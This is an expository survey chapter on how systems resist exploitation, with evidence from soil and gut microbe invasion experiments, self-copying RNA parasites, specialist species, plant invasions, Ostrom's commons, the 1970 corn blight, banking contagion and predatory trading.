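The bacteria and rice experiments each mixed types of a single species. Ecologists have long asked whether a community of many species also keeps out newcomers, but surveys of invaded ecosystems compare places that differ in many ways besides the number of species. In the laboratory, researchers can start with one soil and change the number of microbial species in it.

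van Elsas, Chiurazzi and colleagues (2012), in *Microbial diversity determines the invasion of soil by a bacterial pathogen*, did this for *E. coli* O157:H7, a strain that causes food poisoning. They created some communities by combining bacteria grown in the laboratory. For others they used dilution to extinction, a method in which researchers dilute a sample of soil microbes until the rarer species disappear and then let the rest multiply. With both methods, the invader survived less well in more diverse communities. It also used fewer resources there and used them more slowly, which suggests that the residents were outcompeting it.

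Dilution changes which bacteria are common as well as the number of species. *Microbial Diversity and Structure Are Drivers of the Biological Barrier Effect* used the method to study *Listeria*, another cause of food poisoning. As the dilution increased, one large group of bacteria became less common, two others became more common and some members of a fourth disappeared. If soil loses its resistance after dilution, the cause could therefore be the loss of a few important competitors. Van Elsas and colleagues also assembled communities from cultures, without using dilution, and the agreement between the two methods makes their result more convincing. With either method, however, a community with more species is more likely to include a strong competitor by chance.

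A simpler comparison shows the combined effect of living competitors. Baker, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Survival of Escherichia coli O157 in autoclaved and natural sandy soil mesocosms*, found that *E. coli* O157 took 169 days to die out in steam-sterilised soil and 84 days in untreated soil. This is weak evidence about diversity, because sterilising soil removes common and rare species alike.

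Other results are less favourable to diversity. *Quantification of Persistence of Escherichia coli O157:H7 in Contrasting Soils* reports that in fumigated soil, the same strain survived better where microbial diversity was higher. Diversity accounted for roughly half of the variation in survival in both sandy and clay soils. This is a weaker test of cause than deliberately assembling microbial communities, because fumigation alters soil in other ways, but it shows that the usual relationship can reverse.

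The outcome can also depend on the invader. In *Idiosyncratic invasion trajectories of human bacterial pathogens facing temperature disturbances*, Ascensio-Schultz, Barbier and colleagues (2024) added either *Listeria* or *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which causes infections in hospitals, to soil and tracked the invader for 50 days. They put some of the soil through cycles of heat or of freezing and thawing. The soil with the highest diversity resisted *Klebsiella* better, but the two invaders responded differently to the temperature changes.

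Competition for food could explain some of this variation. Mallon, van Elsas and Salles (2015), in *Microbial Invasions*, argue that diverse communities resist invasion because they use more of the available resources. A sudden supply of extra food should then make invasion easier, and Mallon, Poly and colleagues (2015), in *Resource pulses can alleviate the biodiversity–invasion relationship in soil microbial communities*, found that it can weaken the protection that diversity provides. An adversary might therefore be able to make a diverse soil community easier to invade by adding food.

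Even a failed invasion can have lasting effects. In *The impact of failure*, Mallon, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) found that unsuccessful invaders shifted the soil community away from the resources the invaders use, which could leave more for a second attempt. Experiments that introduce an invader only once would miss this effect, which matters if an adversary can keep trying.

### Gut bacteria and nutrient blocking

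Experiments with gut bacteria give the clearest evidence on whether diversity or one key species provides the protection. Spragge, Bakkeren and colleagues (2023), in *Microbiome diversity protects against pathogens by nutrient blocking*, screened 100 strains of human gut bacteria for their ability to limit the growth of *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and *Salmonella*. They then gave the ten best performers against each pathogen a harder test, in which they added the pathogen to an established culture, moved some of the mixture to fresh food after a day, and counted the pathogens a day later.

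Most of these strains gave no detectable protection alone. Even with the best one, a harmless strain of *E. coli*, the pathogens reached at least 100 million cells per millilitre. All ten strains together reduced *Klebsiella* more than a thousandfold and *Salmonella* about a hundredfold. The ten worst performers together did little or nothing, so having ten species is not enough to provide protection.

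Much of the protection depended on *E. coli*. When Spragge and colleagues left it out of communities of 10 or 50 species, the benefit of diversity was much weaker or disappeared. This is a problem for experiments that pick species at random. If species are drawn from a set of ten, a particular species will be in 20% of two-species communities and 50% of five-species communities. Larger communities would therefore do better on average even if that species alone caused the benefit.

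Spragge and colleagues dealt with this by comparing only communities that contained *E. coli*. Protection still increased steadily with the number of other species. Neither *E. coli* nor the other species gave much protection alone, but together they suppressed the pathogens.

Their explanation is that the community blocks a pathogen by consuming its food. Suppose a pathogen can live on any of ten nutrients. *E. coli* consumes six of them, and the other residents consume the remaining four and three of the six. *E. coli* alone leaves four nutrients and the others alone leave three, so the pathogen can grow in either case, but together they leave none.

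To test this, Spragge and colleagues measured how well the bacteria used 95 sources of carbon. Communities whose diets overlapped most with a pathogen's gave the best protection. Communities with different numbers of species but the same overlap protected about equally well, which suggests that diversity helps because it increases the overlap. They then added galactitol, a sugar alcohol that the pathogens and only one of the ten residents, *E. coli*, could use. They deleted genes to control which bacteria could take it up.

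| Can *E. coli* use galactitol? | Can the pathogen use it? | Does the community still protect? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes |

One unused nutrient was enough to let the pathogen invade. This is strong evidence for the mechanism because changing one ability in one species ended the protection, and removing the same ability from *Salmonella* restored it.

Some species were replaceable. *Bifidobacterium breve*, for example, helped exclude *Klebsiella* from some communities, but more diverse communities without it could protect equally well. This is the degeneracy described earlier, in which different parts can do the same job. Most other strains of *E. coli* could also replace the original strain.

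The pattern held in mice that had no gut bacteria of their own. Animals given 50 species had fewer pathogens in their faeces than those given 10, and leaving out *E. coli* again weakened the protection. Protection required more species in mice than in test tubes, probably because a gut has more varied conditions. Spragge and colleagues used a weakened *Salmonella* that does not inflame the gut, so the experiment measured how many pathogens grew but not whether the animals would have survived a real infection.

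As a final check, the researchers tested the theory's predictions on a new invader, a drug-resistant *E. coli* strain from a patient. They chose five communities of five species that should resist it and five that should not, based only on how many types of protein each community shared with the invader. The strain was typically 100 times less abundant in the communities they expected to resist it.

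Other experiments and reviews suggest that which species are present matters more than how many there are. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *Trophic network architecture of root-associated bacterial communities determines pathogen invasion*, found that the pattern of competition for resources among bacteria around plant roots predicted resistance to a pathogen better than diversity did. *Mechanisms conferring multi-layered protection against intestinal Salmonella Typhimurium infection*, a review, says that nutrient competition works particularly well between close relatives with similar needs. Some natural communities protect their host with little diversity. *Microbiome ecology and antibiotic treatment failure* gives the example of the human vagina, where a few species of *Lactobacillus* dominate and help keep pathogens out.

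Spragge and colleagues' experiments show that the right combination of species can stop a pathogen as it is now, but they do not show that this protection would last if the pathogen adapted. The pathogens spent only two days in a test tube, so they had little chance to evolve the ability to use nutrients that the resident species do not consume. The largest community also had only 50 species, fewer than a human gut can hold.

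### Parasites among self-copying molecules

Cheats can also arise within a system. In *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2020) observed this in a system much simpler than a cell. They started with one kind of RNA molecule, about 2,040 units long, which carries a gene for part of the enzyme that copies it. They enclosed these molecules in tiny water droplets in oil, along with the bacterial machinery needed to make the enzyme.

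Copying errors occasionally delete the gene, leaving a parasite of about 200 units. It cannot make the enzyme but can still use enzymes made by the complete molecules, known as hosts. The parasite multiplies much faster than the hosts because it is so short. Its strategy, always using other molecules' enzymes, is about as simple as an exploitative strategy can be.

Every five hours, Furubayashi and colleagues replaced 80% of the droplets with fresh ones containing no RNA, then shook the mixture so that droplets merged and divided. A molecule therefore had to multiply fivefold each round to keep its numbers steady. The experiment ran for 120 rounds, or 600 hours.

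Parasites appeared within two rounds. In a direct competition, an early parasite multiplied about 200-fold while the original host less than doubled. If that had happened in every droplet, the hosts would have declined by at least 60% a round, and the parasites would eventually have died out with them. But the droplets kept many hosts and parasites apart, so those hosts could multiply, while parasites without a host could not. For about the first 35 rounds, the two populations rose and fell in fairly regular cycles, with parasites outnumbering hosts.

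The hosts then evolved resistance to the early parasite. When the two competed, a host from round 99 multiplied about 700-fold, while the parasite barely multiplied. But by then new parasites about 500 and 1,000 units long were appearing, apparently from hosts that had evolved.

By the end there were at least two lineages of host and three of parasite. *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (2022) describes how they came to coexist and notes that the distinction between host and parasite is not sharp. In an earlier experiment, random mutations had left about 60% of the hosts unable to make a working enzyme, so many molecules that count as hosts may also have been relying on others. In *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity*, simulations suggest that one host and one parasite can persist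 together, as can two hosts and one parasite.

These networks survived exploitation without getting rid of it. It is unclear how much their diversity helped, because the droplets protected the hosts from the start and Furubayashi and colleagues did not compare diverse populations with uniform ones. The results also came from a single run, so another run might have produced different parasites or ended in extinction.

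The RNA also depended heavily on outside help. *RNA World Modeling* points out that nobody has yet made RNA evolve from realistic raw materials without supplied enzymes or other support. In these experiments, researchers added fresh droplets every five hours, regardless of how much the parasites had consumed. Parasites that could permanently exhaust a shared resource might do far more damage.

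## Comparative field studies of species, ecosystems and commons

The experiments with microbes and rice lasted from a few days to two growing seasons. To learn how specialised species, diverse ecosystems and shared resources fare over decades or longer, researchers have to compare existing cases rather than run experiments.

### Whether specialist species decline more

In biology, a specialist is a species that uses a narrower range of foods or habitats than others. Clavel, Julliard and Devictor (2011), in *Worldwide decline of specialist species*, reviewed a decade of studies reporting that generalists were replacing specialists in many settings. They argue that ecological theory predicts this replacement, and that the loss of specialists makes communities more alike in what their species do.

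*Are specialists at risk under environmental change?* (Colles, Liow and Prinzing, 2009) compares evidence from three fields. Some ecologists track living populations, usually for a few decades. Palaeontologists measure how long groups of fossil species lasted, or which groups survived mass extinctions. Other biologists use evolutionary trees, which show how species are related, to infer whether specialist ancestors left many descendants. Findings on whether specialists are at greater risk differ between the three fields, and also depend on what the species specialise in.

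| Evidence | Studies in which specialists did worse |
|---|---|
| Living insects and plants that depend on each other | 13 of 15 |
| Fossils, specialised diet | 8 of 10 |
| Fossils, specialised habitat | 4 of 8 |
| Evolutionary trees | About 20% |

Colles and colleagues excluded studies with the main biases they had identified. Among the few that remained, specialists did worse in 73% of studies of living populations, 45% of fossil studies and 43% of studies of evolutionary trees. These percentages measure how often researchers found a disadvantage, not how large it was, so a field with many slight declines could have a higher percentage than one with a few disastrous ones.

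Specialists may be at a disadvantage partly because they often live in fewer places. A species confined to one valley can die out when that valley changes, whatever it eats. One study that Colles and colleagues cite found that butterflies with limited ranges had three times the extinction risk of butterflies that live almost everywhere.

Boyles and Storm (2007), in *The Perils of Picky Eating*, studied 44 species of insect-eating bats from Australia, Europe and North America and found that species of conservation concern were more likely to have a specialised diet. The breadth of a species' diet did not correlate with the size of its range, so small ranges cannot easily explain the result. But Colles and colleagues cite another study of bats that found no link between diet and decline, so the effect may depend on which species researchers include or how they measure diet.

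A rare species can look specialised merely because people seldom see it. If a species uses ten habitats equally, three sightings will on average place it in 2.7 of them, and thirty sightings in 9.6. If rare species are also more likely to be declining, a researcher who doesn't correct for the number of sightings will find that "specialists" are more likely to be declining, even if specialisation makes no difference. Colles and colleagues found that many studies of living species made no such correction, and considered this the most worrying weakness in that field.

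Decline can also make a species look specialised, since a shrinking population may retreat to the one habitat where it does best. In a heavily farmed country, a species that uses every natural habitat may still count as a specialist, because few kinds of natural habitat are left.

Even an accurate survey can mislead if it reports only an average. Researchers often summarise a bird community by the average specialisation of its members. If a wood has 100 specialist birds and 100 generalists, and the generalists double, the specialists' share falls from half to a third even though there are still 100 of them. In the UK, Sullivan, Newson and Pearce-Higgins found that a strong increase in the most generalist birds accounted for part of the fall in average specialisation.

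These studies suggest that habitat specialists are likely to suffer more than generalists from the rapid changes people are now causing. The evidence on diet specialists is more mixed, except in close partnerships between insects and plants. Local conditions also matter a great deal. Colles and colleagues report that bird species' population trends in France explained only 16% of the variation in their trends in the neighbouring Netherlands.

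### Why there are still specialists

Biologists call the idea that specialisation leads to extinction the dead-end hypothesis. If specialisation always had this effect, most specialists would be recent branches of the evolutionary tree, and they would rarely give rise to generalists. A specialist might lose the ability to change for two reasons. It may have lost the use of other foods as it became better at competing for one. Or it may accumulate mutations that would be harmful elsewhere but do no harm where it lives, so natural selection never removes them.

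Some groups fit the hypothesis. Among *Dendroctonus* bark beetles, species that feed on a single genus of tree appear only near the tips of the evolutionary tree. But seed beetles that specialised in acacias later gave rise to both generalists and specialists on other plants. A group of African plants relied on specialised pollinators that collect their resin, but the plants that reached Madagascar, where those pollinators were absent, came to use a more varied set of pollinators.

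Evolutionary trees can bias the answer, because biologists have to infer what extinct ancestors ate from what living species eat. The methods tend to infer changes from the type that is rare today to the type that is common. In Colles and colleagues' review, every study in which specialists outnumbered generalists rejected the dead-end hypothesis, while a third of the other studies supported it.

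Day, Hua and Bromham (2016), in *Is specialization an evolutionary dead end?*, compared how fast specialists and generalists form new species, die out and evolve into each other in ten groups. In two groups, plants that depend on particular pollinators and flies that depend on particular hosts, specialisation was associated with slower diversification or with the trait lasting less time. In most of the others, they could not distinguish the pattern from what they would expect if specialisation had no effect. This counts against a general rule that specialisation is a dead end, though they could have missed a modest disadvantage.

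Specialists can last because they gain from their narrow fit for as long as conditions hold. Suppose a specialist's numbers grow 3% a year faster than a generalist's in ordinary years, but a bad year halves them relative to the generalist's. About 24 ordinary years make up for one bad one, so the specialist outgrows the generalist over time if bad years come once a century, but not if they come once a decade. This calculation doesn't apply when a bad year can kill every specialist, because no earlier growth can make up for that loss. Specialists face the same trade-off as the forest planted for expected fires, and people are making bad years more frequent for many species.

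Some specialists also depend on less than they seem to. An insect that feeds on one plant may need only a certain chemical in its leaves, and may survive the plant's disappearance if another species with the same chemical arrives. Colles and colleagues suggest that this is why, in studies of living species, specialised diets seem less dangerous than specialised habitats, which are harder to replace.

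They also distinguish specialists that can't use anything else from those that choose not to. An animal with plenty of time to search can wait for its favourite food, so it has a narrower diet than one in a hurry, which has to eat whatever it finds, but it may still be able to switch. If so, it is both specialised and adaptive, and counting the foods it eats will make it look more fragile than it is.

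A generalist species may consist of individuals that each specialise in a different food, much as the resistant bacteria in the CRISPR experiment each stored different pieces of viral DNA. The individuals feed efficiently, and the species survives if one of the foods disappears. Colles and colleagues knew of no study of decline that had separated the diets of individuals from the diet of the species as a whole.

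Whether a species is fragile depends on its surroundings as well as its own traits. Ripa, Klinger and Franzese (2026), in *The rarest invaders*, combined global databases to look for plants that are threatened or declining in their native range but invasive elsewhere. The same species can struggle in one place and spread aggressively in another without changing much itself.

### Whether rich communities keep out invaders

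In 1958, the British ecologist Charles Elton proposed that communities with many species are harder to invade because their members already use most of the food, space and light. Ecologists call this biotic resistance. The laboratory experiments with soil and gut microbes mostly supported Elton's idea when the residents included the right competitors, but those communities lived in small containers and usually faced a newcomer only once.

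Levine, Adler and Yelenik (2004), in *Meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions*, combined published results on invading plants. Competing plants, the diversity of resident species and plant-eating animals all greatly reduced how well invaders established and grew, while soil fungi did not. The animals reduced invasion as effectively as the competing plants did. But Levine and colleagues found little evidence that residents kept an invader out altogether, and concluded that communities rarely resist invasion but limit how common an invader becomes once it has arrived.

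That protection is useful, but weaker than the word "resistance" suggests. An invader that survives at low numbers can spread later if a fire, a drought or a change in farming allows it to. It may also adapt in the meantime.

Whether plant-eating animals protect an ecosystem against exotic plants depends on whether the animals are native. Parker, Burkepile and Hay (2006), in *Opposing Effects of Native and Exotic Herbivores on Plant Invasions*, analysed 63 field experiments that included more than 100 exotic plant species. Native plant-eaters suppressed exotic plants, whereas exotic plant-eaters increased both the abundance of exotic plants and the number of exotic plant species. Parker and colleagues argue that plants are especially vulnerable to unfamiliar animals with broad diets because they have never evolved defences against them, which applies both to exotic plants facing native animals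 and to native plants facing imported ones.

This is some of the better field evidence that specialising a defence against familiar enemies leaves it weaker against unfamiliar ones. The researchers changed which animals could reach the plants, so differences in climate or soil are unlikely to explain the result. The evidence also shows that one successful invader can weaken a community's resistance to the next.

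Observational surveys of species are harder to interpret. Small plots with more native species often have fewer exotic ones, as Elton would expect. But large regions with more native species have more exotic ones too. *Global proliferation of nonnative plants is a major driver of insect invasions* notes that Fridley and colleagues named this the invasion paradox in 2007. The paper attributes the reversal to climate, soil and variety of habitat, which favour native and exotic species alike.

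Both patterns can be true of the same places. Suppose a dry region and a wet region each have two plots.

| Plot | Native species | Exotic species |
|---|---|---|
| Dry region, plot 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Dry region, plot 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Wet region, plot 1 | 20 | 9 |
| Wet region, plot 2 | 25 | 7 |

Within each region, the plot with more native species has fewer exotic ones. But the wet region averages 22.5 native and 8 exotic species per plot, compared with 7.5 and 3 in the dry region. Someone who compared only the regions would conclude that native diversity attracts invaders, when rain increases both. The negative pattern within small plots can also mislead. If a plot has room for only thirty plants, exotic species have less space when native species fill more of it, even if all the species arrived by chance and don't compete in any other way.

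Studies disagree about how often small plots show a negative relationship. *Resolving the invasion paradox* analysed 161 relationships from 87 field studies and found that they varied mainly because of plot size, with negative relationships in small plots and positive ones in large plots. According to *Location-scale models and cross validation to advance quantitative evidence synthesis*, Peng and colleagues combined 204 results from 101 observational studies and found a relationship that was positive on average and stronger in larger plots. *Does regional species diversity resist biotic invasions?* cites a review in which only 8 of 43 cases (19%) were negative. Because of such results, *Scale dependency in native–exotic richness relationships revisited* (Guo 2022) proposes replacing "negative" with "non-consistent" or "non-significant" in the standard model of the paradox.

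The number of exotic species is a poor measure of invasion because most exotic species stay rare and do little harm. A community that keeps twenty exotic species to a few plants each has resisted invasion better than one overrun by a single species. This may be why the surveys seem to conflict with Levine and colleagues, who mainly found that resident species limit how abundant an invader becomes.

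Surveys also cannot establish what causes the pattern. *Biodiversity increases resistance of grasslands against plant invasions under multiple environmental changes* points out that residents and invaders respond both to the environment and to each other, so a correlation between them could arise in several ways. The experiments are therefore a better guide to whether diversity protects against invasion, while the surveys are a better guide to how much that protection matters compared with rainfall, soil and the supply of newcomers. It evidently matters less over large areas. A diverse network may slow an invader without preventing it from settling permanently.

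### Commons that people have kept going

People who share a resource, unlike plants and microbes, can agree on rules against exploitation. Suppose ten herders share a pasture. An extra cow earns its owner 10 but damages the grazing by 20, and the herders share the damage equally. The owner gains 10 and loses 2, so each herder has a reason to add one. If all ten do, each gains 10 and loses 20. Always adding another cow is a simple exploitative strategy, and the biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that it ruins any resource open to everyone.

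In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that many communities had avoided this outcome. She compared irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines with mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan. All of them had lasted more than a century, and the oldest about a thousand years. She also examined fisheries and water supplies where users had failed to cooperate or where their arrangements were fragile.

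The rules varied enormously, so Ostrom looked for features that the long-lasting systems shared and listed eight, which she called design principles. In these systems, everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. The rules suit local conditions, and most of the people who live under them can take part in changing them. Somebody monitors both the resource and its users, and rule-breakers face penalties that start small and increase. Users have inexpensive ways to resolve disputes. The government lets the users organise themselves, and large systems consist of smaller ones with their own rules.

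The other rules have little effect without monitoring. In the pasture example, an extra cow brings its owner a net gain of 8. If cheats have an even chance of getting caught, any fine above 16 removes the expected profit, but if only one in twenty gets caught, the fine has to exceed 160. But watching other people takes time, and each herder would rather leave it to somebody else. Many of the communities Ostrom studied solved this by making monitoring easy or profitable. When farmers take turns with irrigation water, the next farmer in line is already waiting at the channel and will notice if the previous farmer takes too long. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for exceeding their quota of cows kept half of the money.

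Ostrom argues that small first penalties can work because most users are willing to follow the rules as long as others do, and a small fine shows everybody that cheats get caught. Small fines also allow for mistakes and emergencies. A farmer who takes water to save a dying crop pays a little and remains a member, whereas a harsh punishment could turn the farmer into an enemy with no reason to cooperate again. Someone who keeps cheating faces larger fines and may eventually lose access to the resource.

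Users can adapt more fully when they have the power to change the rules, because they can revise a rule that stops working. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey had fought over the best fishing spots, and in the 1970s, after years of trial and error, they found a solution. Each September they drew lots for a list of spots, and every day each boat moved to the next one, which gave everyone an equal chance at the good spots. Anyone who fished out of turn at a good spot would meet the boat whose turn it was, so the rule needed almost no other enforcement.

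None of this required complicated rules. Alanya's system takes two sentences to describe, and a 1517 rule at Törbel simply barred people from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. In Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, the fishers had an elaborate system for taking turns with large nets from the beach. It divided the catch fairly but failed because people could still profit by adding nets. Each net's turn then came round less often, and the fishers wasted money on equipment they could seldom use.

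Ostrom chose many of her cases because they had lasted, which makes it hard to tell what caused their success. People who get on well may find it easier both to monitor each other and to preserve a forest. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás, 2010) checked the principles against 91 studies by many researchers, including studies of failures. It found them well supported and suggested splitting three of them in two. Monitoring the users, for instance, would be separate from monitoring the resource, because a community may do one without the other.

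The review makes it much less likely that the principles merely reflect Ostrom's choice of cases, but it still relies on correlations and on other researchers' judgments of what counts as success. The principles also work best against exploiters whom other users can identify and who expect to stay. A small fine or a bad reputation does little to deter a fishing fleet that empties a bay and moves on. A community has to keep such outsiders out, and it often needs government support to do so.

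## Case histories of failure in crops, finance and software

Case histories can show how a particular failure happened, which field comparisons seldom do. This helps to separate causes that are easy to confuse. A system may be too specialised for the conditions it meets, or its members may all share one weakness. Its parts may be tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one reaches the others before anybody can intervene. Or an adversary may have chosen the disturbance.

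### The corn blight of 1970

Most American corn is a hybrid, which seed companies produce by crossing two inbred lines. The plants that bear the seed must not pollinate themselves, so companies used to pay workers to pull off the tassels, where corn makes its pollen. From the early 1960s, companies avoided this cost by using Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, a trait that stops a plant from making working pollen. The trait is carried in the cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and passes down through the seed parent. By 1970, 85% to 90% of the country's corn had it, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, written soon afterwards.

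The trait also made corn vulnerable to a new form of a familiar fungus. Southern corn leaf blight had been a minor disease in the United States because the usual form of the fungus, race O, did little damage. The new form, race T, makes a toxin that race O does not. JGI's *Cochliobolus heterostrophus race T strain C4*, from the genome institute that sequenced the fungus, explains that race T is highly destructive only to corn with Texas cytoplasm. Such corn carries the gene T-urf13, without which it is not susceptible.

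Race T spread through the south-eastern states between February and June 1970. Damp winds then carried its spores north, and by late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario. In July, forecasters expected an average yield of 83.1 bushels an acre, but the December estimate was 71.7, or 14% less. Later accounts often put losses from the blight at 15% or 16% of the crop. However, Bauer notes that severe drought in some areas also contributed to the shortfall, so the disease alone probably caused a smaller loss.

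There is good evidence that the cytoplasm made corn susceptible to leaf blight. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes an earlier test of inbred lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm. The lines with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible to leaf blight, while the others resisted it. Shike's *When the Corn Died* describes an Indiana farm that planted 15 acres of a new hybrid without Texas cytoplasm in 1970. The field looked so healthy that farmers came from all over to find out what the owner had done differently.

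In the spring of 1970, the plant pathologist Art Hooker warned that American corn hybrids came from many different inbred lines but nearly all had the same cytoplasm. Someone who measured only the variety of genes in the nucleus would have found plenty and missed this shared weakness. Variety protects a population only if its members differ in the feature the exploiter uses, as the rice varieties in Yunnan differed in their resistance to blast.

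Writers disagree about whether seed companies should have foreseen the epidemic. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* argues that it was an unlucky result of a useful technology rather than a grievous error. Genetic evidence gives this view some support. *T-Toxin Virulence Genes* (Haridas, González and colleagues, 2023) reports that race T strains from widely separated places have the same arrangement of toxin genes, which suggests that race T arose only once.

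But companies had some warning. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, reports that the new race had appeared in the Philippines in 1961. JGI describes a similar epidemic in oats, Victoria blight, which depended on another gene that breeders had introduced. The mutation may well have been bad luck, but the loss was so large because most of the crop had the same weakness.

Seed companies responded by going back to pulling tassels. In 1971 they had enough resistant or partly resistant seed for only about half the crop, according to Shike, and Bauer attributes that year's milder outbreak mostly to cool, dry weather. By 1972 the change was complete, and average yields were 10% higher than ever before, according to Pataky (2020). The recovery therefore came from adaptation by the people running the system, who needed a season of favourable weather while they made the change.

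### Banks that failed together

Many banks had similar weaknesses before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and owed one another money. Haldane and May, in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, describe three ways one bank's failure can bring down others. Haldane worked at the Bank of England, and May is the ecologist who showed that large random networks tend to be unstable.

Failure spreads most directly from one bank to another through unpaid loans. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, including 20 in loans to other banks. It owes 76 to depositors and 20 to other banks, so its net worth is 4. If its other assets lose 14 in value, it can still repay its depositors but only half of its debt to other banks, which lose 10 in total. If two similar banks had lent it 10 each, each would lose 5, more than its net worth, and both would fail. If ten similar banks had lent it 2 each, each would lose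 1 and survive.

Each lender's loss on a bad loan shrinks as more lenders share it, but the other two kinds of contagion, through asset prices and through funding, do not weaken in this way. A failing bank may have to sell assets quickly, which lowers their price and hurts every bank that holds them. Each further failure pushes prices down again. Banks may also stop lending to one another to keep their cash. A bank that loses its funding then calls in its own loans, which spreads the shortage. Many people regard this loss of funding as the most important kind of contagion in the crisis.

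Haldane and May also argue that banks can make themselves safer individually while making the whole system more dangerous. Suppose there are two banks and two kinds of asset, and each asset independently has a 1% chance of losing enough value to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. Their simple model gives these results:

| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks hold half of each |
|---|---|---|
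| A given bank fails | 1% | 0.02% |
| Both banks fail | 0.01% | 0.02% |

If two banks spread their assets, each is 50 times less likely to fail. But they then hold the same assets, so they fail together, and the chance that both fail doubles. With five banks and five assets, the chance that all five banks fail rises 26-fold.

Identical banks have far fewer failures overall, which weakens this argument against sameness. In the example with two banks, the identical banks are worse only if a double failure is more than about 200 times as harmful as a single one. A collapse of the whole banking system might be that harmful, but the model cannot be used to determine whether it is. The model also assumes that assets lose value independently, whereas many lost value together in the crisis.

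Before the crisis, banks increasingly relied on short-term borrowing from financial markets, bought similar bundles of loans and used the same kind of model to measure risk. Haldane and May conclude that "homogeneity bred fragility". They note that the five largest banks had become more concentrated and were in trouble, while the five largest hedge funds were less concentrated and in much less trouble. But banks and hedge funds differ in many other ways, and Haldane and May call this evidence tentative.

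Specialisation also played a part. Banks priced complicated financial contracts with methods that were tuned to familiar conditions and assumed that trading would not itself move the market. These methods seemed to work very well during the boom, when that assumption did little visible harm.

Some researchers doubt that such simple models should guide banking policy. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?* quotes the physicist Neil Johnson, who wanted rigorous statistical tests first and compared the approach to flying in a paper plane enlarged to the size of a 747. The economist Thomas Lux was more favourable and thought it essential to use what researchers already knew about networks.

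### When links absorb losses and when they spread them

The size of a loss determines whether links between banks are protective. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) proved this in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* for a model in which each bank has money left after meeting its most senior obligations, such as deposits, wages and taxes. One bank then suffers a loss, and if it cannot pay its debts to other banks, they may default too.

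In their model, n banks each earn a and have senior obligations of v, so their total spare money is

n(a − v)

If one bank suffers a loss below a certain threshold, and banks owe each other enough for losses to spread, the safest network is one in which every bank borrows equally from every other. Only the bank that suffered the loss defaults, because the others can absorb its unpaid debts. The most fragile network is a ring, in which each bank borrows from only one other and so passes its whole shortfall to that lender.

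Once the loss exceeds the total spare money, the fully linked network becomes as fragile as the ring, and every bank defaults. Separate or weakly linked groups then do better. For example, suppose ten banks with 2 units of spare money each can form either one fully linked network or two separate, fully linked groups of five.

| Loss at one bank | Defaults in one network of ten | Defaults in two groups of five |
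|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 5 |
| 25 | 10 | 5 |

A group of five has only 10 units to spare, so it collapses after a loss of 15, which the larger network can absorb. After a loss of 25, the separation saves five banks by leaving more of the loss with the failed banks' depositors and other senior creditors.

This result helps to reconcile the view that links between banks share risk with the view that they spread it, both of which have been applied to the crisis. In the model, the danger comes from tight coupling and requires neither specialised banks nor an adversary. But the theorem cannot show whether the losses of 2008 were above the threshold. It also covers only contagion through unpaid debts, and Haldane and May thought falling prices were almost certainly a more important route.

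Haldane and May recommend barriers between parts of the financial system and larger reserves, especially for banks whose failure would do the most damage. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, larger reserves raise the loss threshold. Barriers help only when a loss exceeds that threshold, and they can make smaller losses worse.

### Predatory trading

Banks can bring each other down by accident, but a trader can also deliberately profit from a rival's distress. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) studies trading that exploits or causes a rival's need to sell.

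Suppose a share costs 100, and every share sold lowers the price by 1. A fund that has to sell 20 shares pushes the price down to 80 and receives an average of 90 a share. If a rival with 20 shares learns of the forced sale and sells at the same time, the price falls to 60, and both sellers receive an average of 80. The rival then buys back its 20 shares at an average of 70 as the price recovers to 80. It ends up with the same number of shares and a profit of 200, which is the amount the fund lost because of the rival's selling.

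Predation is profitable when trades easily move the market price and the distressed fund's holdings are large compared with what other traders can buy. It is most intense when there are few predators. Brunnermeier and Pedersen also show that a trader can profit by causing a rival's crisis, and that the resulting price fall can push other traders into difficulty.

Some rules for limiting losses make traders easier to exploit. A stop-loss order, for example, is an instruction to a broker to sell when the price falls to a certain level. This is sensible protection against an ordinary fall, but a rival who knows the level may be able to push the price down and trigger the sale. The defender who always guarded the region hit last was also vulnerable to a rival who knew the rule.

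The historical evidence is less clear than the theory. *Business Week* alleged that Goldman Sachs and others sold assets in 1998 because they knew a large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, would have to sell them too. Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe this sort of evidence as anecdotal. They also cite a study by Cai, which found that some Chicago traders exploited what they knew about the fund's positions in Treasury bond futures.

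Some researchers see signs of predation in the stock market crash of 1987. An official inquiry, the Brady Report, found that institutions following a strategy called portfolio insurance sold mechanically as prices fell, and that more aggressive institutions sold because they expected this selling. The motive for such trades is hard to infer, because someone who sells before an expected fall may want to exploit the forced sellers or simply to avoid a loss.

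Large funds often protect themselves through secrecy, because rivals have more trouble exploiting a fund when they don't know what it owns or when it must sell. But secrecy also makes it harder for a fund to borrow in a crisis, since it has to tell potential lenders that it needs money. Secrecy may also leave regulators and lenders less able to see how losses could spread.

### Software that failed everywhere at once

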